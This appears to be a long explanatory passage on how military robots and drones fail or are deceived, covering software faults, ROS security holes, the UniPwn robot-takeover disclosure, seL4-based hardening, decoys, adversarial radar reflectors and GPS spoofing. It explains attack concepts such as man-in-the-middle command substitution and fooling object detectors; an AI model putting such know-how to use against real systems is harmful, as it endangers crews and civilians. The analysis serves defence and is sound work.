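In February 2007, American F-22 fighters left Hawaii for Japan on their first overseas deployment. At the International Date Line "all systems dumped", a retired general told CNN, according to a transcript in Defense Industry Daily. Restarting the systems didn't help, and the pilots followed tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. Government Executive's *Raptor’s Roost* (2007) reports that the general in command called it "a minor issue" and that neither the Air Force nor the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, explained the cause. According to Time, Lockheed had a software patch within 48 hours.

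The date line is a plausible cause because longitude jumps there from 180° west to 180° east. An aircraft that flies from −179.9° to +179.9° has moved 0.2 degrees, but a program that subtracts one number from the other gets 359.8. Public information does not show whether the F-22's code made this mistake. The pilots could follow a tanker by eye, but an uncrewed aircraft with the same fault would have been lost over the Pacific.

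The US Navy had a series of faults while testing drone boats in 2025. In May it tried to launch 30 boats running Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril, but they rejected their inputs and idled. Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes a Wall Street Journal investigation in which four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody corrected the software's configuration. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that Anduril said it had fixed the fault before testing resumed, and that large trials are the right place for such problems to surface.

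In the June accident, a support boat was towing a GARC, a 16-foot drone boat made by BlackSea Technologies, out to sea with its engine in neutral. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), describes how an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that unlocked the GARC's autonomous mode. In that mode, the software had to keep the GARC 80 metres from every other object, but it was still tied to the support boat. The GARC sped off, swung back and forth across the support boat's bow and capsized the boat, throwing its captain into the water. Another crew steered between him and the drone, and a third pulled him out unhurt.

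The 80-metre rule makes sense at sea, and the software seems to have been applying it, but nobody had planned for a tow rope. In its first statement, quoted by DefenseScoop, the Navy mentioned only an "inadvertent command" and did not say whether a person or a machine had sent it. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode clearly.

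In July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California, and another rammed it and flew over its deck while officials were still dealing with a software glitch. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the collision as apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind. Jeans, reporting for Reuters, cites an unnamed person with direct knowledge who blamed both summer accidents on software failures and human error. Poor communication between the boats' own systems and other companies' autonomy software was part of the problem. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software.

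Robots usually respond to a fault by stopping, which is safe for a robot alone in a field. In a moving formation, a stopped boat becomes an obstacle that the other boats have to detect. A lost communications link can stop boats just as bad code can. In August 2025 a Starlink outage left two dozen of the Navy's boats adrift for almost an hour, according to Reuters' *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*.

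When Manson described the 2025 tests, the programme's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the Navy had done a live-fire exercise with the GARC by July 2026.

### A crash in April 2026

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter that General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after takeoff and was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) says the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president describes the autopilot as a new high-performance design. Test flights resumed in May after a software change.

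An autopilot needs these two figures to know how hard to push with the control surfaces. Suppose a 3-tonne aircraft (an invented figure) has its centre of gravity 10 cm further back than the software assumes. The weight then produces an unplanned twisting force of

3,000 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.1 m ≈ 2,900 newton-metres

which pushes the nose up. At high altitude there may be time to correct this, but just after takeoff there is very little.

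An Air Force colonel told Breaking Defense that the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". He has a point, because a fault that destroys an empty prototype is better than one that appears in war. But it takes many tests to show that a machine is reliable. If a machine fails on a share *p* of its flights, the chance that *n* flights in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, an air force needs about 3,000 flights without a failure, in conditions like those of war. More trials also don't help if each is too short to expose the fault, and a Patriot could have passed any number of eight-hour trials.

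### Open doors in ROS

A security hole is a weakness in the code that an attacker can use. Many robots share security holes because their makers use the same free software, the Robot Operating System (ROS). Despite its name, ROS is a set of libraries that runs on top of an ordinary operating system and carries messages between a robot's programs. One program publishes messages under a topic such as "speed commands", and any program that subscribes to the topic receives them.

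*Trusted Operations of a Military Ground Robot*, by Santoso and Finn, explains why ROS 1 had no real security. The American company Willow Garage developed ROS in 2007 for a single research robot on a good Wi-Fi network. In a laboratory, checking each sender's identity would have been a nuisance with no obvious benefit. ROS 1 therefore sends messages unencrypted and cannot check who sent them. Companies and armies then adopted it because it was free, flexible and familiar.

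This leaves robots open to a man-in-the-middle attack, in which an attacker secretly sits between two machines that appear to be connected directly. When the operator orders the robot forward, the attacker can substitute a different order, which the robot then carries out. *Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (2020) describes a worse variant, in which the attacker also replays old, normal readings to the operator's screen so that nothing looks wrong.

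Authentication is the standard defence. The sender and receiver share a secret key, and the sender uses it to calculate a short code from each message and a running counter. The receiver can detect a changed message because the code no longer matches, and a replayed message because its counter is out of date. ROS 2, the newer version, offers authentication and encryption, but users have to switch them on. *RIPA* (2026) reports that running ROS 2 without them is still the common practice.

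ROS 2's security features do not always stop an attack, even when they are switched on. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) describes an attack that hijacked a robot as it picked up and placed objects, while the operator's display kept showing the normal task. The attack worked in all 100 trials with ROS 2's security on and all 100 with it off. It altered messages before the security software processed them, so the software protected messages that were already false. The forged readings also passed checks for impossible speeds or unnatural joint movements in 87 to 100 percent of attempts.

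A defence outside the robot did better against an attacker who broke in through the network. In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026), a monitor compared the addresses of machines on the network with a stored list and detected all ten attempts to insert a machine between the controller and the robot. The monitor would probably not detect an attacker already inside the robot's computer.

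### The GVR-BOT experiment

Santoso and Finn tested attack detection on the GVR-BOT, a US Army research robot that weighs about 12 kg, drives at up to 2 metres per second and runs ROS 1. Halfway through a ten-minute drive, a man-in-the-middle attack replaced the driving commands with unrelated data, and the robot stopped responding to its controller.

Another computer recorded 33 values ten times a second, including battery voltage, motor speeds, and the speed the operator had ordered. The researchers turned these values into small coloured images and trained an image-recognition neural network to tell normal driving from an attack. They trained it on half the data and tested it on the rest.

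| Method, using one sample at a time | Accuracy | Attacks caught | False alarms during normal driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, three matching results in a row | 99.2% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Neural network alone | 98.2% | 100% | 3.6% |
| Support vector machine, an older learning method | 91.2% | 100% | 15.5% |

At ten samples a second, a false-alarm rate of 1.6 percent means about ten false alarms a minute, though they may come in clusters. A crew would soon switch off such a detector. With five samples per image and the same voting rule, the network made no mistakes, but a ten-minute recording is too short to rule out a rate of one false alarm an hour.

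The attack was also easy to detect because the robot stopped following its operator's orders, which the operator would have noticed too. The experiment did not test subtler methods that a careful attacker might use, such as turning the robot by a few degrees or replaying plausible readings. In a press release, the University of South Australia (2023) described the algorithm as 99 percent successful in "preventing" an attack, but the experiment measured only detection. Making the robot stop when the algorithm detects an attack would be simple, but an attacker who wants it to stop would then only need to trigger the alarm.

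### Robots that can infect each other

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov disclosed a flaw in two robot dog models and two humanoid models from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. The flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up the robot's Wi-Fi. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), an attacker within radio range could take complete control of the robot's computer. An infected robot could then look for others nearby and take them over without human help.

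The researchers called their disclosure UniPwn. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the public advisory that credits them, reports that they first contacted Unitree on 14 May and that the company replied in July that a fix might take years. They published on 20 September, when the current software on all these models still had the flaw.

In the spring, Makris and Finisterre had already found that an open web service showed the location of Unitree's older Go1 robot dogs and let anyone watch their cameras without logging in, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two more ways to take full control of a Unitree humanoid, made public on 27 August 2026. Unitree had closed part of one in July, but owners had no confirmed software version that fixed either.

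These are commercial robots, but an army that buys them off the shelf also gets their security holes. Bluetooth usually reaches only tens of metres, so an infection would spread poorly among robots scattered along a front. It would spread more easily in a depot where they charge side by side. If each infected robot took over one more every minute (an invented rate), one infected robot would become 1,024 in ten minutes.

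Such an infection needs robots that share a flaw. Ukraine's mix of models gives it some protection, because a single flaw is unlikely to expose the whole fleet unless the models share a component.

### A helicopter that hackers could not take over

The strongest response to these faults was HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that its teams worked on two aircraft: a small quadcopter open to all the researchers, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A red team of professional hackers attacked both.

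At the start, the red team could take over the systems remotely. By the end, according to DARPA, the engineers were confident enough to let the team attack the Little Bird in flight with two test pilots on board. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* dates such a flight to February 2017, in Arizona. The attackers used rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick. They damaged some subsystems but could not endanger the flight.

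The defence used seL4, a microkernel, to keep programs separate. A microkernel is a very small program that controls which parts of memory other programs may use and which programs may exchange messages. Engineers put the flight-control connection and the encryption in their own compartments, so an attacker who broke into the camera software's compartment could not reach them. Researchers had proved mathematically that seL4 enforces this separation, but most of the software inside the compartments had no such proof.

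In August 2021 DARPA let attendees at DEF CON, a hacker convention, attack the quadcopter. Gernot (2021), writing for seL4's developers, reported that the kernel had defeated them "comprehensively". The developers have an interest in that result, and a convention gives attackers little time. The red team's failure is better evidence, because attacks in the same exercise had succeeded before the engineers rebuilt the software. Industry has been slow to adopt seL4. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported only an initial integration of the kernel with its drone mission software, eight years after the Arizona flight.

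### What a proof covers

A proof that code is correct starts with a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. For a program that limits a robot's speed to 2 metres per second, the specification might be that the output lies between −2 and 2 for any input number.

Testing can only try examples. A program with two 24-bit inputs has 2⁴⁸ combinations, about 281 trillion, and a computer running a million tests a second would need nine years to try them all. A proof covers every case by reasoning. For example, it can show that the code gives a permitted result whether the incoming number is below −2, above 2 or in between. A separate program then checks every step of the proof.

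A proof shows only that the code meets its specification. An attempt to prove that the Patriot's range gate stays on target however long the system runs would have failed and exposed the clock error. But the designers expected the missile battery to move every few hours. If they had specified eight hours of running, the proof could have succeeded and 28 soldiers would still have died.

A proof would not have stopped the drone boat in June 2025 either, because the mistaken command came from a real operator through the proper channel, and the software had no rule about tow ropes. Proofs also depend on the hardware working as its makers describe. Learned models are even harder to prove correct, because nobody can write an exact specification of what a tank looks like.

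False data can pass through correct code too. The Little Bird's camera can lock on to a point on the ground, and the helicopter then circles it. "So the aircraft is being guided by the camera itself," an engineer on the project said in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). An attacker in the camera's compartment might therefore influence the route without touching the flight controls, unless other software checks the camera's data. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack that threatens both the HACMS approach and software that monitors a drone's behaviour in flight.

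### AI on both sides

By late 2026, AI systems can search code for exploitable flaws and write long proofs that a computer checks. Obscure supply robots were once safer because few skilled people would spend weeks studying their software. An attacker can now give that work to an AI system, and a crashed drone may supply the code, as the one in Zaporizhzhia did.

Defenders can run the same search before they deploy the robot, and they have the original source code. In a hypothetical example, a robot's software has 20 exploitable flaws. The defender has a set chance of finding and fixing each flaw, and the attacker, searching independently, has a separate set chance of finding each one.

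| Defender finds | Attacker finds | Chance that the attacker has at least one unfixed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 64% |
| 90% | 50% | 64% |
| 99% | 90% | 17% |

If attackers and defenders both get better tools for finding flaws, the balance between them may not change at first. The defender gains once nearly all the flaws have been found, because attackers then have few left to find. If both sides use similar AI systems, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whichever side looks first. The defender should be first while a robot is still in development, but may not be once it is in the field.

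Proofs could remove whole classes of flaw, but the main obstacle has been the labour of writing them. AI reduces that labour, and nobody has to trust the AI because the checking program rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. People still have to check that the specification describes what they want. For example, an AI system can prove that a boat always stays at least 80 metres from other objects, but people have to check that the specification accounts for a tow rope.

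Finding a flaw also does not fix the robots that already have it. In the cases above, the delays were often longer than a battlefield would allow:

| Case | Start | Result | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | Israeli data reach the Army | Corrected software reaches Dhahran | 15 |
| F-22, 2007 | Systems fail in flight | Patch ready | About 2 |
| Unitree, 2025 | Researchers contact the company | Flaw made public, still unfixed | 129 |
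| YFQ-42A, 2026 | Crash | Return to flight announced | 45 |

AI can shorten this delay by speeding up diagnosis and programming. It does less to speed up delivery, which in 1991 required finding space on an aircraft to Saudi Arabia. One-way attack drones have an advantage because the next batch can leave the factory with corrected code. Ground robots that stay in service need updates in the field, and the update channel needs its own authentication, or an attacker can use it to install a program on every robot at once.

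## Decoys and disguise, from 1999 to 2026

Even a robot with flawless code acts on what its sensors detect, and an enemy can deceive them. Armies deceived human observers long before they deceived robots. In the spring of 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to drive its army out of Kosovo, and the Yugoslavs set out decoys, objects that imitate real targets. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) describes fake weapons made of logs and wheels, and a fake bridge of plastic sheeting that NATO "destroyed" many times. In The Independent's *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, an unnamed Yugoslav official says that missile crews replaced their batteries with mock-ups after firing.

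The pilots had a poor view. They generally stayed at medium altitude to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and only 21 of the 78 days had good weather, according to *Disjointed War*, a study of the campaign by the American research institute RAND. The published counts of what they hit differ enormously:

| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
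| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The Yugoslav general who gave the third set of figures also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft, so he is not a reliable source. Newsweek's figures came from a NATO team that searched the bombed sites on the ground.

NATO's inquiry examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. According to *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999), investigators found 26 wrecks, accepted another 67 strikes based on other evidence, rejected 19 as duplicates, could not confirm 60, and concluded that the remaining nine had hit decoys.

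Nine out of 181 is 5 percent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), in which a former Air Force consultant defends NATO's count, gives 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes, or about 2 percent. Both percentages are minimums, because NATO validated a strike if one other source supported the pilot's report, and that source could be the cockpit video, in which a good decoy looks like a tank. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the 5 percent would rise to 38 percent.

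The missing wrecks are hard to explain. *True Blue* argues that the Yugoslavs took damaged tanks home on about a hundred heavy transporters. *Disjointed War* counters that the Yugoslavs had few such transporters, and that the ground team found no drag marks. Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations show only nine fewer tanks after the war (1,016, down from 1,025), though Yugoslavia supplied those numbers itself.

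Decoys probably saved fewer tanks than trees, villages and cloud did. But they made counts of the damage unreliable, and three months after the bombing stopped, NATO was still arguing about what it had destroyed.

### Eight Marines and a robot

A detector can identify a tank only from what it learned from its training images, while a pilot who doubts that the tank is real can also consider why there are no tracks behind it.

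Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA test of a robot that was supposed to detect people approaching a squad. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells this account. A squad of Marines walked around in front of the robot for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two approached under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way. Another held a stripped fir tree in front of him as he walked.

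The detector "had been trained to detect humans walking", Scharre writes in a passage that Business Insider quotes. The training formula explains why that mattered. The error *E* that training reduces is an average over the *n* pictures in the collection:

*E* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*

Here *e*₁ is the error on the first picture, and so on. If none of the pictures shows a person somersaulting, failing to recognise one adds nothing to *E*, so training doesn't correct the failure. Training on six days of walking Marines would have favoured weights that respond to an upright body or swinging legs, and a somersaulting Marine has neither. Researchers call it distributional shift when a system receives data unlike its training data.

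The box is a slightly different case, because a detector that labels it as a box is right. A human guard would also notice that the box was moving. An alarm triggered by any movement would have caught all eight Marines, but dogs and windblown bags would also have set it off.

Eight successes are good evidence of a weakness. A detector that caught such tricks one time in three would miss eight in a row only about 4 percent of the time ((2/3)⁸). This calculation assumes that the attempts were independent, but the Marines shared some of their tricks. They also had an advantage over most enemies because they had watched the robot's training and knew what it covered.

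Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not show what AI could do in 2023. A detector trained on a far larger and more varied dataset would probably recognise a man doing somersaults. But the Marines needed only a day to find the gaps in six days of data, and a larger dataset also has gaps, though they are harder to find.

The Marines were hiding and needed a false negative, whereas a decoy has to cause a false positive, which means copying whatever features the detector relies on. The log guns in Kosovo had to look real to a person. A decoy meant for a detector might work even if it looks wrong to a person, and researchers can compute patterns that do this, but a builder who knows nothing about the model does best to copy the real thing.

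### A point on the radar

Some sensors detect so little detail that a target is easy to imitate. Since August 2024, Russia has sent Gerbera and Parodiya drones into Ukraine among its armed Shahed-type drones. The Gerbera is made mostly of foam and the Parodiya of wood, which both return a weak radar echo. Édouard Maurin (2026) explains in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that both drones carry a Luneburg lens to strengthen the echo.

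A Luneburg lens is a ball that bends radio waves more strongly near its centre than at its edge. Waves arriving from one direction all meet at a point on the far side, where a metal cap reflects them back the way they came. Most objects scatter a radar's energy in all directions, but the lens returns nearly all the energy it catches to the radar. For an ideal lens of radius *R* and a radar of wavelength *λ*, the radar cross-section, which measures the strength of the echo, is

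*σ* = 4*π*³*R*⁴ / *λ*²

At a radar wavelength of 3 cm, an ideal spherical lens 20 cm across would have a radar cross-section of about 14 square metres, the same as a metal sphere more than 4 metres wide, though a real lens reflects less back to the radar.

On an air-defence radar screen, the decoy looks like a Shahed. "For us, it's just a point on the radar," Colonel Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, told the Associated Press, according to Ukrinform's *AP*. The point has a speed, a direction and an altitude, but crews cannot identify the drone in flight, so they have to jam it or shoot at it.

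The best figures for the decoys' share come from the monthly counts of the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that uses official Ukrainian data. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 5,131 drones launched that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and 2,066, or 40 percent, were decoys. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, puts the share for the same month at 38 percent. In April 2026 Russia launched 6,583 drones, 34 percent of which were not strike drones, according to the institute's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*.

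Maurin cites media reports of 50 percent, a figure that looks too high for 2026. All these shares are less exact than they seem. If nobody can tell the drones apart in flight, the official split presumably depends on wreckage and on how each drone behaved.

### What each decoy costs the defender

Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000. The cost of stopping one depends almost entirely on the weapon used. The table assumes a price of $10,000 per decoy and one shot at each of December's 2,066 decoys. At that price, the decoys would have cost Russia at most about $21 million.

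| Weapon | Price per shot | Defender's cost per dollar of decoy | Cost for 2,066 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 | $0.25 | $5 million |
| Helsing's new interceptor missile | up to $100,000 | up to $10 | up to $207 million |
| Short-range anti-aircraft missile | $450,000 to $1 million | $45 to $100 | $930 million to $2.1 billion |

The middle price is the manufacturer's, reported in Sprenger (2026), *Helsing unveils interceptor missiles designed to chase Russia's fast-flying Geran drones*. Misses raise all the costs in proportion. If half the Stings missed, shooting down each decoy would take two on average and cost $5,000, which is still less than the decoy may have cost.

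Ukraine therefore tries not to fire missiles at such targets. UNITED24 Media reports that it uses truck-mounted gun teams, Gepard anti-aircraft guns and jammers against the drones, and saves its scarce missiles for the most urgent threats. Against those weapons, a decoy no longer clearly costs Russia less than Ukraine spends to stop it.

Firing a laser at a decoy uses no missiles, but it still takes time. The laser in the earlier example can stop 12 drones before an attack arrives, so it can stop all of them if 12 armed drones attack alone. If eight decoys fly with them and the crew cannot tell which are which, the laser stops an average of 12 × 12/20 = 7.2 armed drones, and nearly five get through.

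Whether to shoot at a particular drone comes down to a simple comparison. If *p* is the chance that the drone is armed, *D* the damage it would do and *c* the cost of stopping it, shooting is worthwhile when

*p* × *D* > *c*

When 60 percent of drones are armed, launching a $2,500 Sting interceptor is worthwhile if an armed drone would do more than about $4,200 of damage, which is nearly always the case. For a $450,000 missile, the damage would have to be at least $750,000. Telling real drones from decoys is therefore most valuable to a defender whose weapons are expensive or in short supply.

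CEPA, a think tank in Washington, quotes an analyst who thinks machine learning could eventually tell decoys from attack drones by their size, motor sound and flight pattern. The Gerbera is smaller than a Shahed, so a camera or microphone can pick up a difference that the decoy's reflective lens hides from radar.

### Maurin's proposal

Maurin argues that military deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, as well as the enemy commander. He wants armies to plan deception at every level from the section to the corps, so that the false signals support one another and fit the real manoeuvre.

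Maurin's evidence comes from Pokrovsk, where he worked in a command post in January 2025. On his first mission, he pretended over the radio to be in a trench called Homar and asked for help. The Russians were listening, and two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker to check the trench with a third, unarmed person, apparently a prisoner. The fake call had revealed who held the position. Maurin's side later used similar calls to pretend to hold ground while it evacuated survivors elsewhere.

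Humans reacted to that call, not automated classifiers. Maurin writes that the effect on classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result", and that many targeting chains are not automated anyway. His candour about the missing evidence makes his argument more credible, but he also founded Fog Defence, which makes electronic decoys that replicate the signals of military units, so he would profit if armies took his advice.

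Maurin sets two tests for a decoy: whether the enemy spends more to attack it than it cost, and whether it gives its own side freedom of action. Cheap drones make the first test harder to pass. A $10,000 dummy vehicle (an invented price) has to draw 20 FPV drones at $500 each before the enemy's spending matches its cost. The dummy could still pass the second test by drawing drones away from a road for an hour while a convoy uses the road.

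He adds that even a decoy that fails to deceive will take up an analyst's attention or a classifier's capacity before the enemy rejects it. This is doubtful for a classifier, because one more object in a picture usually takes very little computing. But decoys could seriously delay the people who check the classifier's results. If a team can check 60 detections an hour and the area normally produces 30, decoys that add another 90 an hour make the backlog grow by 60 an hour. After three hours, a new detection waits three hours for a person to look at it, and a real tank will have moved by then.

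Armies are acting on similar ideas before they are proven. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed machines in the US Army's new concept of operations. Ukraine has its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences.

### Teaching the detector the trick

Once people have identified a decoy, engineers can add pictures of it to the training data with the label "decoy", so the detector can learn to recognize it. Maurin accepts this objection, and expects a new decoy to work mainly when a system first encounters it.

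In a RAND study of a related trick, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in radar images. This kind of radar builds up a picture of the ground, unlike the air-defence radar that shows only a point. They then simulated corner reflectors about 30 cm wide, metal corners that bounce radar waves straight back and appear as bright spots. The score in the table is mean average precision, which measures how well the detector both draws the box in the right place and names the right vehicle.

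| Test images | Score |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors scattered at random | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

Retraining removed nearly all the effect. The researchers also point out that bright reflectors attract attention, so hiding a vehicle under one may lead to a check by a second sensor or a human analyst.

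Zhang and colleagues studied how to hide vehicles and left decoys for future work, but one of their results is relevant here. Scattering bright spots around the scene made no measurable difference to the score, which suggests that a reflector alone would be a poor fake tank for an imaging radar. The lens works on a Gerbera because air-defence radar does not detect shape.

The retrained detector was also tested against the same trick it had been trained on. The enemy can move the reflector or use a bigger one, and Zhang and colleagues expect that a large enough reflector could obscure the entire scene.

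### How long retraining takes

In a war, the time before the fix arrives may matter more than the final score. Zhang and colleagues estimate it for each stage:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Noticing that the enemy is deceiving the system | Highly variable |
| Developing a software fix or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Sending out the software | Hours |
| Training people in new procedures | Weeks |

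Noticing that a decoy has worked depends on luck, on how often people check the system's results, and on any statistical alarms. This may well be the slowest stage. In Kosovo, NATO had teams on the ground, cockpit videos and satellite pictures, but months later it still could not determine what 60 of its 181 strikes had hit. If an attack drone has no radio, its makers may never learn that it dived at a dummy.

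Suppose it takes a week to notice a new decoy and two weeks to develop a fix. At December's rate of about 67 decoys a day, about 1,400 would arrive in those three weeks. If defenders fired a $100,000 missile at each, the delay would cost about $140 million, far more than the few engineers and computing time needed for the fix.

*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, after Ukrainian interceptors had become able to catch the slower ones. A defender who needs three weeks to retrain its model could spend most of such a month with an outdated one.

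### Comparing several sensors

A second sensor can expose a decoy that nobody has seen before. An inflatable tank may look real in a camera image but cold in a thermal one, and a log made to look like a gun gives off no radio signals. As an invented example, suppose that a camera, a thermal camera and a radar each accept 90 percent of real tanks and 30 percent of decoys, and that their errors are independent.

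| Rule | Real tanks accepted | Decoys accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90% | 30% |
| At least two of three agree | 97% | 22% |
| All three agree | 73% | 3% |

Requiring all three sensors to agree rejects nearly every decoy but also misses more than a quarter of the real tanks. A decoy builder can also make the sensors less independent by adding a heater to fool the thermal camera and a reflector to fool the radar. These additions make the decoy more expensive, which helps the defender somewhat.

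More sensors don't help if the software combines their data badly. Zhang and colleagues cite an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had laser, radar and camera sensors, and nobody was trying to deceive it. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed the label on the woman and her bicycle at least six times, and each change erased the record of where she had been. Without that record, the software could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

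Cost is the bigger limit for robots. A large reconnaissance drone or a command post can compare readings from several sensors, but a $500 attack drone usually has only one camera. This kind of drone is also the robot most likely to choose a target without anyone watching.

### A decoy with a warhead

Retraining a defender's system to ignore a decoy can create a new weakness, because the enemy can then disguise a real weapon as that decoy.

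In November 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence published details of Russia's Gerbera-2, an enlarged version of the Gerbera foam decoy. Militarnyi's *Range of Up to 1,200 km* (2026) describes it as an attack drone. Mukhina (2026), in *HUR*, reports that it can carry a warhead of up to 25 kg for 1,200 km and has anti-jamming antennas and a camera for spotting interceptors. These additions make the Gerbera-2 more expensive than the original, whose low price made it a good decoy.

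Even if a classifier recognised every Gerbera, the defender would still have to decide whether to shoot, because a Gerbera can carry a warhead. If only one in twenty were armed, launching a Sting would be worthwhile whenever an armed one could do more than $50,000 of damage. For a $450,000 missile, the threshold would be $9 million. A defender with plenty of cheap interceptors can shoot at everything and hardly needs the classifier, while one with only missiles has to rely on the label and will sometimes be wrong. A Gerbera-2 with a warhead has already turned up on the coast of Poland, where someone who knew only the older model could have mistaken it for a harmless piece of foam.

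## False positions and false motion, from 2011 to 2026

A robot that identifies every object correctly will still fail if its navigation data are false. In December 2011 Iranian state television showed a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American stealth drone that the CIA used for surveillance. Its left wing was dented, and banners hid its undercarriage. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, the drone had come down at Kashmar, 140 miles (225 km) inside Iran.

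US officials accepted that Iran had the drone but disputed Iran's account of how it got there. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the newspaper that specialists had jammed the drone's radio link, forcing it onto autopilot, and then sent it false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. He said the two places were at almost the same altitude, but the difference of a few metres had damaged the drone's underside. US officials blamed a malfunction, and a senior official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous".

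There are two technical objections to the engineer's story. The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) points out that the RQ-170's procedure for a lost link did not include landing by itself at its home base. The drone should also have been using encrypted military GPS signals, which are extremely hard to forge. Some experts suggested that Iran could have jammed those signals if the drone was programmed to fall back on the unencrypted civilian ones. WIRED's *Iran’s Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) concluded that the claim "isn't implausible", but that the attack would have been much harder than the engineer implied. The damage to the drone's underside is not conclusive, because a forced landing after an engine failure could also have dented it.

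### The helicopter test in New Mexico

Todd Humphreys's group at the University of Texas set out to learn whether false signals could take over a drone that used civilian GPS. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a test on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was a Hornet Mini, a five-foot robot helicopter of a kind police forces use. It cost $80,000, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*.

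The helicopter was hovering autonomously about 18 metres above the ground when a transmitter on a hilltop began sending false GPS signals. These made its receiver report that it was rising, so the autopilot flew it down. A safety pilot stood by to stop it going out of control. The group says the transmitter was 620 metres away, while WIRED's *Drone Hijacking?* (2012) puts it at one kilometre. WIRED also reports that the device cost about $1,000 and its software took four years to develop.

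The helicopter's partial safeguard failed. Its software took height readings only from an altimeter and ignored GPS height. But it still used GPS vertical speed to predict the next height, which was enough to bring the helicopter down.

Shepard and colleagues found it much easier to crash a drone than to steer one. To steer it, the attacker has to know its true position to within metres at every moment and predict how the autopilot will react. That was manageable with a small helicopter hovering in a known spot but would have been far harder with a stealth aircraft in flight, so the test makes Iran's account only slightly more believable.

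### Why satellite signals are easy to imitate

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, and a receiver on the ground collects roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts from each one. A transmitter 10 km from the receiver is 2,000 times closer than the satellite. Since received power falls with the square of the distance, the transmitter needs only a four-millionth of the satellite's power to produce an equally strong signal at the receiver.

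Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light:

distance = *c* × delay

An error of one microsecond therefore makes the satellite seem 300 metres too near or too far. With four satellites, the receiver can work out its position and correct its own clock. The format of the civilian signals is public, and for decades the signals, like ROS 1 messages, carried nothing to prove where they came from.

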